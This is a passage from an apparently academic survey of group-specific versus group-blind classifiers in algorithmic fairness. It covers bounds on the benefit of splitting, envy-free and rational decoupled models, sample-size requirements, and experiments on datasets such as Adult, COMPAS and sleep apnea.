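To decide whether separate models are worth having, a developer needs a measure that applies to one particular population. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, call theirs the benefit of splitting. It is the loss of the worst-off group under the best group-blind model, minus the loss of the worst-off group under the best separate models:

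$$\epsilon=\min_{h}\,\max_{g}L_g(h)\;-\;\max_{g}\,\min_{h}L_g(h)$$

Here $h$ is a model, $g$ is one of two groups and $L_g(h)$ is the model's loss in that group. The first term uses a single model for both groups, chosen to minimize the higher of the two losses. The second term uses the best model for each group. The cost of coupling instead compares separate models with coupled ones.

The main loss in the paper is the average gap between predicted and true risk, $L_g(h)=\mathbb{E}\,\lvert h(x)-y_g(x)\rvert$, where $y_g(x)$ is the share of people in group $g$ with features $x$ who have the event. In the earlier heart attack example, 40% of the men and 20% of the women with a raised blood value have a heart attack. The best group-blind prediction is 30%, which is ten percentage points off for both sexes. Separate models would be exactly right, so the benefit of splitting is ten points. But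 at a decision threshold of 50%, neither design flags anybody, so splitting changes no decisions despite this large benefit.

With unlimited data, giving each group its own model cannot increase any group's loss, because each model could be identical to the shared one. The highest group loss therefore cannot rise, so the benefit cannot be negative. The benefit can be zero even when one group gains. If women's loss is 20 points under either design and separate models reduce men's loss from 10 points to 5, the highest group loss is still 20 points and the benefit is zero.

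Wang and colleagues also calculate that the benefit for the average person is at most the minority's share of the population multiplied by the average gap between the groups' true risks among minority members. For a minority of 5% and a gap of 20 percentage points, the average benefit is at most one point. A developer who checked only average accuracy could easily overlook a change that matters a great deal to the minority.

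### Different outcomes and overlapping features

A group-blind model gives identical records the same prediction, so the benefit of splitting depends on how much risk differs between groups for people with the same record, and on how often the two groups have similar records.

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much men's and women's records overlap. For any set of records, such as all those with a raised blood value, the share of men whose records fall in it may differ from the share of women whose records do. The TV is the largest such difference over all possible sets. It is 0 if men's and women's records have the same distribution and 1 if no man has a record that a woman could have.

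In a shorter 2021 paper, *The Impact of Split Classifiers on Group Fairness*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues work out three extreme cases for models that can use any rule.

Splitting has no benefit if the same features imply the same risk in both groups. One model can then be right for both, even if, for example, the men are on average much older and sicker than the women.

If the groups have the same distribution of features, the benefit is exactly half the average gap in risk:

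$$\epsilon=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\lvert y_1(x)-y_0(x)\rvert$$

To see why, note that for any record, the distance from a prediction to the men's risk plus its distance to the women's risk is at least the gap between the two risks. Averaged over all records, the two groups' losses add up to at least the average gap, so the larger loss is at least half of it. A shared model that predicts the midpoint of the two risks for every record gives both groups a loss of exactly half the average gap. Separate models have no loss, so compared with the best shared model, splitting lowers the larger loss by half the average gap.

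If the groups' features do not overlap, splitting again has no benefit, however different the outcomes. Any given set of feature values then occurs only among men or only among women, so a group-blind model can make the same predictions as separate models without taking sex as an input.

Most populations lie between these extremes. Suppose a raised blood value means a risk of 60% for men and 40% for women, and a normal value means 30% for men and 10% for women. The gap is always 20 points, and only the overlap varies:

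| Men with a raised value | Women with a raised value | TV | Best group-blind prediction (raised, normal) | Benefit of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50%, 20% | 10 points |
| 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 60%, 10% | 4 points |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 60%, 10% | 0 points |

In the middle row, a raised value is more common among men, so the best group-blind model predicts the men's risk for anyone with a raised value and the women's risk for anyone with a normal one. Its predictions are right for 80% of each group and off by 20 points for the other 20%, for an average error of four points.

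For other populations, Wang and colleagues give a lower and an upper bound:

$$\tfrac12\max_g\{D_1(g)-D_2(g)\,d_g\}\;\le\;\epsilon\;\le\;\min\Big\{\min_g D_2(g)\sqrt{1-\mathrm{TV}},\;\;\tfrac12\max_g D_1(g)\Big\}$$

$D_1(g)$ is the average gap in risk among members of group $g$, and $D_2(g)$ is the root mean square of that gap, which gives large gaps more weight. $d_g$ (Marton's divergence) is another measure of how much the groups' feature distributions differ, and it also runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. The two bounds are equal if the groups have the same outcome pattern or the same distribution of features. If the features do not overlap, the upper bound is zero, and so is the benefit, since it cannot be negative. In other cases the bounds can be loose. For the middle row of the table, the bounds are 3.3 and 10 points, and the true benefit is 4.

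The same researchers also define the benefit of splitting for the false error rate, the higher of a group's false positive and false negative rates. They compute this benefit without choosing a family of models. The developer estimates the risk in each group and the probability that a person with a given record belongs to each group, then solves two small optimization problems with standard software. On artificial data where the true benefit was known, this method came closer to it than training group-blind and separate models and comparing them.

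### How flexible models reduce the benefit

Developers choose a rule from a limited family, such as linear models, and the best group-blind rule may lie outside that family. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

Suppose the feature is a hormone level that averages $-\mu$ in women and $+\mu$ in men. Women fall ill if their level is above the women's average, and men fall ill if theirs is below the men's average. A separate cut-off for each sex therefore predicts illness perfectly.

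A group-blind model that can use only one cut-off is wrong for at least half the men if it predicts illness above the cut-off, and for at least half the women if it predicts illness below it, wherever the cut-off is. Its lowest possible error rate for the worst-off group is therefore 1/2, which it achieves by predicting that nobody falls ill. The benefit of splitting is 1/2, the same as the gain over tossing a coin.

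If the family includes intervals, the group-blind rule "ill if the level is between $-\mu$ and $+\mu$" makes few mistakes. It is wrong only for women whose level is above the men's average and men whose level is below the women's average, and such people become rare as the groups move apart.

| $\mu$ | TV | Benefit with one cut-off | Benefit with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 50 points | 15.9 points |
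| 1 | 0.68 | 50 points | 2.3 points |
| 2 | 0.95 | 50 points | 0.003 points |

The people, the outcomes and each group's own best model are the same in both columns. Only the family of models has changed.

For a restricted family, Wang and colleagues replace the gap in true risk with the disagreement between the two groups' best models. Let $A_g$ be the average difference between the predictions of these two models for members of group $g$, and let $\lambda$ be the models' average loss, each in its own group. Then

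$$\tfrac12\max_g A_g-\mathrm{TV}-3\lambda\;\le\;\epsilon\;\le\;\min_g A_g.$$

The upper bound holds because a developer could give everybody the men's model, which would raise the women's loss by no more than the disagreement between the two models. The lower bound is useful only if the models disagree often, the features overlap heavily and both models are accurate. With a disagreement of 50 points, a TV of 0.1 and an average loss of two points, the benefit of splitting is at least nine points. In the hormone example with $\mu=1$, the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is 52 points, so a benefit of 2.3 points and one of 50 would both fit the bounds.

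Neural networks can represent far more rules than a cut-off or an interval. For a network with one hidden layer of $k$ units, the paper proves that

$$\epsilon\;\le\;\min_g D_2(g)\sqrt{1-\mathrm{TV}}+\frac{2RC}{\sqrt{k}},$$

where $R$ is the width of the range of possible features and $C$ measures how sharply the rule that the network has to approximate varies. A hundred times as many units reduces the last term to a tenth. If the groups' records also barely overlap, the whole bound is close to zero and splitting has almost nothing to add.

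A larger network does not help when records overlap. For any group-blind model, the worst-off group's loss is at least $\tfrac12(\max_g D_1(g)-\mathrm{TV})$. In the heart attack example, where men and women have the same blood value, every network is off by at least ten points for at least one sex. Only more information can help, such as the person's sex or another feature that distinguishes the high-risk patients.

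Wang and colleagues conjecture that, when groups differ in both outcomes and features, simpler families of models generally benefit more from splitting. If that is right, a developer with a linear model could often get much of the gain by switching to a more flexible group-blind model. The new model still wouldn't take sex as an input, but much of its improvement would come from using other features as proxies for sex. An organization that chose a group-blind model to treat men and women alike would therefore not achieve that goal.

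### When separate models do worse

The guarantee that no group loses depends on knowing the true risks. Suppose the true risk is 25% for men and 20% for women, and the training data contain thousands of men but few women. A shared model predicts about 25% for everybody, which is five points too high for women. A separate model for women predicts the frequency observed among the women in the data, so its accuracy depends on how many there are. With 16 women, that frequency is typically off by ten points, so splitting makes the women's predictions about five points worse. With 64 women, the two designs are about equally accurate. With 400, the separate model is typically off by only two points, so splitting makes the women's predictions about three points better.

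*CTRL Your Shift* (2025) gives a more general account of this trade-off, for many small datasets from different locations. The extra error from pooling depends on how complex the model is, how random the outcomes are, how much the locations differ and what share of the data comes from elsewhere. That share matters because a large outside dataset can outweigh a small local one. In the example, a shared model trained on equal numbers of men and women would predict 22.5% and be only 2.5 points off for each.

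If the groups do not differ at all, splitting only wastes data. *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) compares one regression trained on all the data with an average of regressions trained on separate clusters, when every cluster has the same true coefficients. The pooled regression is more accurate. Its advantage grows with the number of features, as long as each cluster has more records than features, and disappears when records far outnumber features. This is indirect evidence about decoupled classifiers, because the study averages the clusters' models instead of using each one only on its own cluster.

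Wang and colleagues extend their bounds to models trained on limited data. They replace $A_g$, TV and $\lambda$ with the values in the sample and then allow for chance by adding a term $\Omega$ to the upper bound and subtracting it from the lower one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the benefit on new people lies between the two. The term is

$$\Omega=4\max_g\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(6n_g)+2\ln(8/\delta)}{n_g}},$$

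where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from group $g$. $V$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity: the largest number of records that a family of models can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with ten features and an intercept it is 11. Leaving out constants and logarithms, $\Omega$ grows as $\sqrt{V/n}$, where $n$ is the size of the smaller group. Four times as much data from that group roughly halves the uncertainty, and a model four times as complex roughly doubles it. More data from the larger group does nothing to reduce it.

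With $V=11$ and $\delta=0.05$, the figures are as follows:

| Examples from the smaller group | $\sqrt{V/n}$ | Full term $\Omega$ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 23 points | 365 points |
| 8,000 | 3.7 points | 70 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 points | 7.5 points |

No loss can exceed 100 points, so the full guarantee rules out nothing with 200 examples, and with 8,000 it is still too weak for any practical decision. $\Omega$ falls below ten points only with more than 500,000 examples from the smaller group. Like the guarantee for the DECOUPLE algorithm, the formula is more useful for comparing situations than for predicting the result in any one of them.

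The term also penalizes splitting with flexible models, because a richer family increases $V$. A richer family can also reduce the benefit of splitting by improving the group-blind model. A developer who trains a separate complex model on 200 women therefore has less to gain from splitting, and risks a larger loss, than one who trains a simpler model.

Simulations are more informative about small groups. *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups* (2024) used artificial data in which a small group shared some coefficients with a large one. In some runs, the small groups had 100 members and the large ones 300. When the coefficients were equal in both groups, a coupled model did about as well as a method that lets the small group borrow information from the large one. As the coefficients diverged, the coupled model did worse by comparison. When more of the coefficients differed,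 the borrowing method did no better than fully separate models, because there was less to borrow. The more the groups' coefficients differ, the less sharing data helps and the more splitting does.

Good results on the training data can also mislead a developer. *When Personalization Harms* (2022) proves that training one model per group is enough to satisfy both rationality and envy-freeness on those data. A coupled model has no such guarantee, which is why error could rise for women over 60 in the sleep apnoea data even on the records used for training. But because separate models satisfy the conditions in training almost automatically, their success there is weak evidence that they will do so for new patients. To find out whether each group gains, the developer needs separate test data with enough people from every group.

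Checking that personalization helps every group quickly becomes impossible to do reliably as the number of groups grows. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) considers a test of whether a personalized model improves results by at least 0.01 for every group, when individual gains have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 23 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 8.4 million groups. Even with data on eight billion people, roughly the world's population, each group would have only about 950 members, and any test could be wrong more than 25% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

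### The experiment on 40 datasets

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on 40 datasets from OpenML. They prepared the data as Dwork and colleagues had, again using a stand-in for the sensitive attribute. Every group had between 8,000 and 10,000 examples.

On each dataset they trained a group-blind logistic regression and a separate one for each group. They did the same with decision trees of depth 7, which apply up to seven yes-or-no tests to each record and can have as many as 128 leaves. When training the group-blind models, they adjusted each group's weight to keep the worst-off group's loss low. The 2018 experiment lacked this harder baseline.

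They measured disagreement by applying both groups' models to every record and comparing the predictions. To estimate the TV, they trained a small neural network to predict the group from the other features. If the network could tell the groups apart easily, the features overlapped little. They then compared the observed benefit with what the bounds implied:

| Groups' best models | Groups' features | Benefit expected from the bounds | Benefit observed |
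|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Any | Small | Small on every such dataset |
| Different | Similar | Large | Large on both such datasets (numbers 122 and 1169) |
| Different | Different | Undetermined | Substantial on every such dataset with logistic regression; small on some with trees, such as number 1240 |

The first two rows test the measurements more than the theory, since the bounds are theorems and could fail only through chance or poor estimates of the disagreement and TV. The last row is more informative because the bounds leave the answer open there. The observed difference between logistic regression and trees supports the conjecture that richer families benefit less, but it is only a pattern across one set of datasets and two kinds of model. The paper shows the size of each gain only as a color on a chart, so it is hard to judge how much accuracy the trees lost by being group-blind.

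Only two of the 40 datasets met the condition for a guaranteed large gain. The condition is strict because the disagreement must be more than twice the TV even when both models are perfect. Most developers whose groups have clearly different best models would therefore still have to train both shared and separate models and compare them on held-out data. Low disagreement is more useful in practice, because it is easy to measure once the separate models exist and is a good reason to keep the shared one.

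Like the 2018 experiment, this one is limited by its stand-in attributes, and it is also limited by its group sizes. The researchers required 8,000 examples per group to avoid small-sample effects. This makes the test fair for a theory about unlimited data, but it leaves out the main risk of splitting, which is that a group may have too little data. The two groups were also nearly equal in size, with a ratio of at most 10 to 8. In many applications one group is several times larger, and an ordinary shared model fits the larger group more closely. Separate models might then help the minority more than they did here, or harm it more if it has too little data.

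An earlier version of the paper did include small groups. It used logistic regression on 85 datasets, 47 of them from the experiment by Dwork and colleagues. On some datasets, such as number 915, separate models left the worst-off group with a higher loss than the shared model did. This became rare as the number of examples in the smaller group increased. The benefit of splitting also closely followed the disagreement between the groups' models, except on datasets with small samples or little overlap in features.

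## Letting groups prefer their own model: a recursive method tested on five datasets

Separate models can raise average accuracy, or help the worst-off group, and still leave another group worse off than before. One way to prevent this is to require that every group prefer its own model. Economists call a division of goods envy-free if nobody would swap their share for someone else's. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to classifiers in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*.

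They measure how much group $z$ gets out of a model $h$ by the share of its members who receive the favorable result, such as a loan. If this benefit is $B_z(h)$, separate models give "preferred treatment" when

$$B_z(h_z)\ \ge\ B_z(h_{z'})\quad\text{for all groups } z, z',$$

where $h_z$ is the model for group $z$ and $h_{z'}$ is another group's model. A single shared model always meets this condition, because there is nothing to swap. A second condition, "preferred impact", requires that each group get at least as many favorable results as under a model that gives all groups equal shares.

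In a test on 20,000 artificial records, separate models trained only for accuracy were right 87% of the time. They gave the favorable result to 16% of one group and 85% of the other. The first group would have done better under the other group's model, which would have given the favorable result to 20% of its members. Adding preferred treatment to the training raised the first group's share to 20% and left accuracy at 87%, but the other group's share was still 84%. A single model that gave both groups the favorable result at equal rates was right only 57% of the time.

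### Accuracy as what a group prefers

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, kept the idea of preference but replaced favorable results with accuracy. They had medicine in mind, where doctors are supposed to do the best they can for a patient (beneficence) and to do no harm (non-maleficence). Training the most accurate model for each group serves the first principle. For the second, they require two conditions:

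$$\text{Rationality:}\quad R_z(h_z)\le R_z(h_0)\quad\text{for every group } z$$

$$\text{Envy-freeness:}\quad R_z(h_z)\le R_z(h_{z'})\quad\text{for all groups } z, z'$$

$R_z(h)$ is the error rate of model $h$ on new members of group $z$, and $h_0$ is the group-blind model. If rationality fails for a group, its members would get a lower error rate by withholding their sex or age, and if envy-freeness fails, by lying about it.

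Ustun and colleagues say that under these conditions the majority of each group prefers its assigned model. This is true if people judge a model by their group's error rate, but it doesn't mean that most members get a better result. Suppose two models disagree about 10 of 100 women, and the women's own model is right about six of those 10. The group's error rate falls by two percentage points, but four women lose a correct result.

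The paper illustrates the case for separate models with two groups whose outcomes follow opposite patterns. Each person has two yes-or-no features.

| Features | Group A: event, no event | Group B: event, no event | Best rule for A | Best rule for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50, 101 | 100, 50 | No | Yes |
| 0, 1 | 101, 50 | 50, 100 | Yes | No |
| 1, 0 | 101, 50 | 50, 100 | Yes | No |
| 1, 1 | 101, 50 | 50, 100 | Yes | No |

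Separate models misclassify 200 of the 604 people in A and 200 of the 600 in B, or 33% of each. A shared model makes the same prediction for everyone in a row, so in each row it is wrong for about a third of one group and two thirds of the other. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to about 100%. Ordinary training results in A's rule in every row, because A has one more person per row, and this gives B an error of 67%. A shared model that must be equally accurate for both groups has an error of 50% in each, the same as tossing a coin, so both groups would prefer separate models.

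### How much data a guarantee needs

The two conditions concern new people, and a developer sees only a sample. Ustun and colleagues prove that separate models satisfy both conditions with probability at least $1-\delta$ if every group has at least

$$n_z\ \ge\ \frac{64\ln|\mathcal{H}|+4\ln\!\big(2|Z|^2/\delta\big)}{\hat\varepsilon_z^{\,2}}$$

training examples. $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of classifiers that training chooses from and $|Z|$ the number of groups. $\hat\varepsilon_z$ is the group's smallest margin in the training data, meaning how far its error under its own model lies below its error under the best alternative. The margin has to be positive.

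With two groups, 1,000 possible classifiers, $\delta=0.05$ and a margin of ten points, the numerator is $442+20=462$, so each group needs about 46,000 examples. Halving the margin raises this to 185,000. Going from two groups to twelve raises the requirement per group by only 3%, but the same data then have to cover six times as many groups.

This is far more than most datasets have. The paper's sleep apnea dataset covers 3,016 people in six groups, or about 500 per group, and at that size the formula requires a margin of 97 points. The lung cancer dataset has nearly 16,000 people per group and would still need a margin of 17 points, while the largest gain for any group there was 2.8 points.

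Nearly all of the requirement comes from the first term, which is needed because the developer picks the classifiers using the same data used to measure the margin. If the developer tests fixed classifiers on fresh data, that term disappears and the requirement falls from 46,000 examples to about 2,000. This is a good reason to hold back some data for testing, as the method does.

### Growing and pruning the tree

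When there are several attributes, a developer also has to decide which ones to split on. Training a model for every combination of sex and age band may leave some groups with too few people. DECOUPLE handles small groups with transfer learning, while Ustun and colleagues let several groups share a model. For example, young men and old men might each have their own model while all women share one.

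The method represents each such arrangement as a tree and works as follows:

1. Train the group-blind model on everybody. This is the root of the tree.
2. Consider every way to split one existing branch by one attribute that it has not yet used. Skip splits that would leave a group with too little data.
3. For each possible split, train a model on each new branch and compute a score for the risk that the resulting tree violates a preference.
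4. Keep the tree with the lowest score, save a copy, and repeat from step 2 until no split is possible.
5. Test all the saved trees on held-out data and discard any with a detected violation.
6. Among the remaining trees, choose the one with the lowest error for the worst-off group. A developer can substitute another goal, such as the lowest overall error.

The method checks preferences in the smallest groups that the attributes define, even when several of these groups share a model. Otherwise, a model for all women could look good on average while harming old women.

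The risk score adds up one term for each comparison between a group's own model and an alternative. For a group of $n_z$ people and a difference in error of $\hat\Delta$, the term is

$$4\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 n_z\hat\Delta^2\big).$$

With 500 people and a difference of ten points, the score is 0.33. With 2,000 people and the same difference it is 0.0002, and with 500 people and a difference of five points it is 2.1. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the score is useful for ranking trees but not for estimating the risk. It favors splits that produce large differences in large groups.

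On the held-out data, the method compares two models with McNemar's test, which uses only the people for whom the models give different answers. If the models were equally accurate, each would be right for about half of them. The test assumes that the group prefers its own model and rejects this assumption only if the alternative is right clearly more often. A tree with nine models for twelve groups needs 108 tests. Some would reject the assumption by chance, so the method divides the 10% significance level by the number of tests, which gives about 0.09% for each.

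### Why the method counts mistakes

Most training methods minimize a smooth stand-in for the number of mistakes, such as the logistic loss, because it is much easier to optimize. As a result, a group's own model can make more mistakes than the shared one, even on the group's training data.

Suppose a group has 100 members and one feature. The feature is −1 for 45 people who have no event, +1 for 45 people who have one, and 10 for ten outliers who have no event. The rule "yes if the feature is above zero" makes ten mistakes. Logistic regression penalizes confident mistakes on the outliers so heavily that its best weight for the feature is exactly zero. It predicts a 45% risk for everybody, so at a threshold of 50% it flags nobody and makes 45 mistakes. If the shared model uses the first rule because other groups have no such outliers, this group does much worse with its own model.

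If training minimizes the error count itself, a group's own classifier makes no more mistakes on that group's training data than the shared model or any other group's model, because the search for the best classifier included those models too.

Ustun and colleagues write the search as an integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each person has a variable that is 1 if the model misclassifies them and 0 otherwise, and a solver finds the linear classifier with the fewest errors. Solving the program would take far too long in the worst case, but their problems often took only minutes.

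A classifier trained this way gives only a yes or a no rather than an estimate of risk, so calibration doesn't apply, and a clinic that wants to treat everyone whose risk is above 1.5% can't use it. Its training also gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight.

### The five datasets

The experiments used data on income, sleep apnea, lung cancer and two kinds of reoffending. Ustun and colleagues first balanced the number of people with and without the outcome in each group, so the error rates differ from those a hospital or court would see. They used half of each dataset to grow the tree, a quarter to prune it and a quarter for the final test.

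| Dataset | People | Groups | Models used | Largest gain for any group | Change in the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income above $50,000) | 49,440 | 12 | 9 | 10.0 points | +1.9 |
| Apnea | 3,016 | 6 | 2 | 30.8 | −6.8 |
| Arrest (COMPAS data) | 7,168 | 6 | 2 | 2.2 | −2.6 |
| Cancer | 62,916 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 | +0.8 |
| Violent (COMPAS data) | 10,960 | 6 | 6 | 14.4 | −8.4 |

The gains are in accuracy compared with the shared model. The last column shows how much the gap in accuracy between the best and worst classified groups changed. The gap widened on two datasets, which the method allows as long as no group loses accuracy.

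The next table gives the number of violations detected on the test data at a 10% significance level. The alternatives were separate logistic regressions and the method of Zafar and colleagues, each split by either one attribute or all of them. Ustun and colleagues also ran their own tree procedure with logistic regression instead of error counting.

| Method | Adult | Apnea | Arrest | Cancer | Violent |
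|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zafar, one attribute | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Zafar, all attributes | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic regression, one attribute | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Logistic regression, all attributes | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree with logistic regression | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tree with error counting (full method) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the full method had no detected violations. The tree procedure alone does not explain this, since it had five violations when used with logistic regression, about as many as the simpler methods. Counting mistakes directly seems to have mattered more. The comparison is a little unfair to Zafar and colleagues, who designed their method around favorable outcomes.

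On the arrest data, separate logistic regressions for all six groups raised one group's accuracy by 11.5 points but had three violations. The more cautious full method used only two models, and no group gained more than 2.2 points.

The 30.8-point gain on the apnea data warrants some skepticism because the test set had about 750 people, or 125 per group on average, and the figure is the largest gain among six groups on one split of the data. The paper gives the largest gain on each dataset but not the smallest, which would be better evidence of whether the method does harm. Overall error differed little between the methods, so the large changes were in small groups.

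### What "no detected violation" establishes

A test may fail to detect harm because it has too little data. Suppose a group has 100 people in the test set, and its own model and the shared model disagree about 20 of them. If the shared model is right about 13 and the group's own model about 7, the group's error is six points higher with its own model. McNemar's test still doesn't detect a violation at the 10% level, because 13 out of 20 could easily be chance. The shared model would have to be right about at least 14 of the 20 for the test to detect one.

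The threshold is much higher in the pruning step because of the correction for multiple tests. With 108 tests, the shared model would have to be correct on 18 of the 20, a difference of 16 points, before the method discarded the tree. The correction reduces the risk of discarding a good tree by chance, but it also makes harm to small groups harder to detect.

The results therefore make large losses in large groups unlikely, but they do not show that every group was at least as well off. On the adult data, the tests flagged no losses in 108 comparisons. This is also some evidence that most groups preferred their own model, because tests at the 10% level would otherwise probably have flagged a few losses by chance.

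Ustun and colleagues call their approach optimistic and mention the opposite one, in which a group gets its own model only if there is enough evidence that it helps. One of the two selection rules in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* falls between these approaches, giving each group whichever model did better on validation data, however small the difference.

Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, put the burden of proof on the personalized model. Their test assumes that at least one group is worse off until the data show that every group gains by some minimum amount $\varepsilon$. With $d$ equally large groups of $m$ people, there are always cases in which the test is wrong with a probability of at least

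$$1-\frac{(1+4\varepsilon^2)^{m/2}}{\sqrt d},$$

whatever procedure the auditor uses. With 50,000 people and a minimum gain of one point, this passes 50% when the number of groups goes from eight to 16, so an auditor can use at most three yes-or-no attributes. Even if all 3,016 people in the apnea data were available for testing, the figure for six groups and a one-point gain would be 55%. Larger gains are easier to confirm, and for five points the formula no longer sets any limit on those data. These are worst cases, and real data may be kinder.

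Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show that training results can be misleading. They added sex, race and immigration status to a coupled logistic regression on the adult data. On 24,720 held-out people, overall error fell from 19.5% to 19.3%, but error rose in six of the eight groups. In one group of about 250 people, adding these attributes reduced error by 1.1 points in training but increased it by 1.2 points on the held-out data. Suriyakumar and colleagues checked rationality and envy-freeness in clinical prediction models.

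### Whether people prefer accuracy

Both conditions assume that a group wants the most accurate model. This is usually reasonable in medicine, but a loan applicant may well prefer a mistake in their favor. Suppose 100 women apply for loans and 50 of them would repay.

| | Women's model | Men's model |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 40 | 60 |
| Approved, would default | 5 | 18 |
| Refused, would repay | 15 | 8 |
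| Errors | 20 | 26 |

The women's own model is more accurate for them, so it satisfies envy-freeness as Ustun and colleagues define it. But 20 more women would get a loan under the men's model, so the women's model fails preferred treatment. The conflict also occurs in practice. When Zafar and colleagues trained separate models for accuracy on COMPAS, income and New York police-stop data, at least one group in each dataset would have received more favorable results from the other group's model. Requiring preferred treatment removed the conflict with almost no loss of accuracy.

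However, *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) cites earlier work showing that more loans can harm a group later, because lending to people who are likely to default can lower the group's average credit score. In the paper's own model, a regulator forces a bank to make two groups equally well off but has to guess how much borrowers value a loan. A wrong guess can leave the disadvantaged group worse off than with no rule at all, but the rule still helps whenever the regulator is right about which group is disadvantaged.

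Evidence on what people want is limited. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) reports an online experiment with 579 workers. The researchers described an algorithm that awards a qualification for better-paid tasks, then told each worker at random that they had passed or failed. Workers told they had failed rated the algorithm 1.04 points less fair on a seven-point scale than those told they had passed. Seeing error rates that differed widely between groups, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, lowered the rating by 0.41 points. This suggests that people's own results affect their view of an algorithm's fairness more than its unequal error rates do. However, the workers didn't choose between models, so the experiment doesn't show which model they would have picked.

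People's preferences may also depend on when they are asked. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) distinguishes envy-freeness, under which nobody regrets their group membership before the decision, from "prejudice freeness", under which nobody regrets it afterwards. A woman who would repay a loan might accept the more accurate model in advance, then regret accepting it after it refuses her.

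Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), in *Envy-Free Classification*, object to using group preferences because a result that suits the group can be plainly unfair to some of its members. They instead require that no individual prefer another's treatment. People can still be treated differently, so Bob may receive a credit card with a higher fee than Alice's if its rewards suit him better. But the developer has to know each person's preferences, and a rule that leaves nobody envious in a sample may still leave new people envious. If the rule can take any form, a sample of $4^q/2$ people can be too small when there are $q$ features. For ten features, that is over 500,000 people. A simpler family of rules requires a much smaller sample.

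### Learning the groups when labels are missing

A developer may not know anybody's sex or race, for example because a hospital removed this information to protect privacy. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, have a computer find the groups itself. A small neural network assigns each person to one of $K$ groups based on their other features, and each group has its own logistic regression. The network and the regressions train together to maximize

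$$\frac1K\sum_{k}\Big\{\big[\hat R_k(h_0)-\hat R_k(h_k)\big]+\frac1K\sum_{j}\big[\hat R_k(h_j)-\hat R_k(h_k)\big]\Big\}.$$

$\hat R_k(h)$ is the error of model $h$ on the training examples assigned to group $k$. The first bracket measures how much lower a group's error is with its own model than with the shared one (rationality). The second makes the same comparison with the other groups' models (envy-freeness).

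This expression is hard to optimize directly, so Cai and colleagues use a simpler, smooth version and add a penalty that keeps the groups from becoming too unequal in size. With two groups, the simpler version subtracts 3/4 of a point when a person's own model is wrong and adds 1/4 of a point when the other group's model is wrong about that person. The added 1/4 point encourages the two models to specialize, but it also lets training reduce envy by making the other group's model worse without helping anyone.

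The main test used two learned groups on five datasets, with averages over five random splits. These are the accuracies on four of them:

| Dataset | Attribute for the split | One shared model | Separate models by attribute | Learned groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Race | 81.3% | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| Violent | Race | 81.4% | 79.9% | 81.9% |
| German (credit risk) | Sex | 70.7% | 65.9% | 74.2% |
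| Bank (response to marketing) | Age | 88.9% | 88.8% | 90.2% |

On the fifth dataset, the arrest data, learned groups reached 65.7% accuracy and the shared model 63.8%. The improvement on the violent data is not reliable, because another comparison in the same paper gives 83.2% for the same setting. Splitting by a protected attribute gave lower accuracy than the shared model on all four datasets in the table. The largest loss was on the German data, which cover only 1,000 people.

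Cai and colleagues also report a "probability of fairness without harm". A person counts as harmed if their own model is wrong about them while the shared model or another group's model is right, so people whom every model gets wrong count as unharmed. On the adult data, the split by race was less accurate than the learned groups but scored higher, at 91.6% compared with 90.7%, because there were more people whom every model got wrong. Subtracting accuracy from each score puts their share at about 11% with the split by race and about 7% with learned groups.

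Because the method assigns people to groups using only their other features, the whole system is group-blind in the usual sense. It is also much more flexible than the single logistic regression it is compared with, which probably explains some of the improvement. A neural network of similar size, trained on everybody, would have been a more informative comparison. A standard clustering method, which groups people with similar features without using outcomes, achieved much of the same gain, reaching 82.9% on the adult data and 73.2% on the German data.

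The paper also compares learned groups with some of the 2019 results on the adult, arrest and violent datasets, and reports no violations for learned groups on any of the three. It says the other methods fail to meet this standard, but it omits the full tree method, which had no violations either. The comparison is also loose because the 2019 figures come from differently prepared data, with 10,960 people in the violent dataset instead of 4,743, and the new figures come from the point where test accuracy was highest.

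The conditions differ most in whom they protect. Ustun and colleagues checked up to twelve groups defined by attributes such as sex and marital status, whereas Cai and colleagues checked the two groups that the network had created. On the arrest data, one of these contained more non-white men under 45 and the other more non-white women aged 25 to 45, but both were mixtures. White women over 45, for instance, could be spread across both groups and lose accuracy in each without violating the conditions. Detecting this would require demographic labels, which the method does not use.

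## Six clinical prediction tasks: lower error, worse calibration

Error rate is a good measure for a model that only has to answer yes or no, but doctors often need a risk they can explain to a patient or a ranking of whom to treat first. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore judged group-specific clinical models by error, AUC and ECE. When they replaced a group-blind logistic regression with a separate one for each group, error fell on five of six datasets, but ECE rose on all six.

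### Datasets and designs

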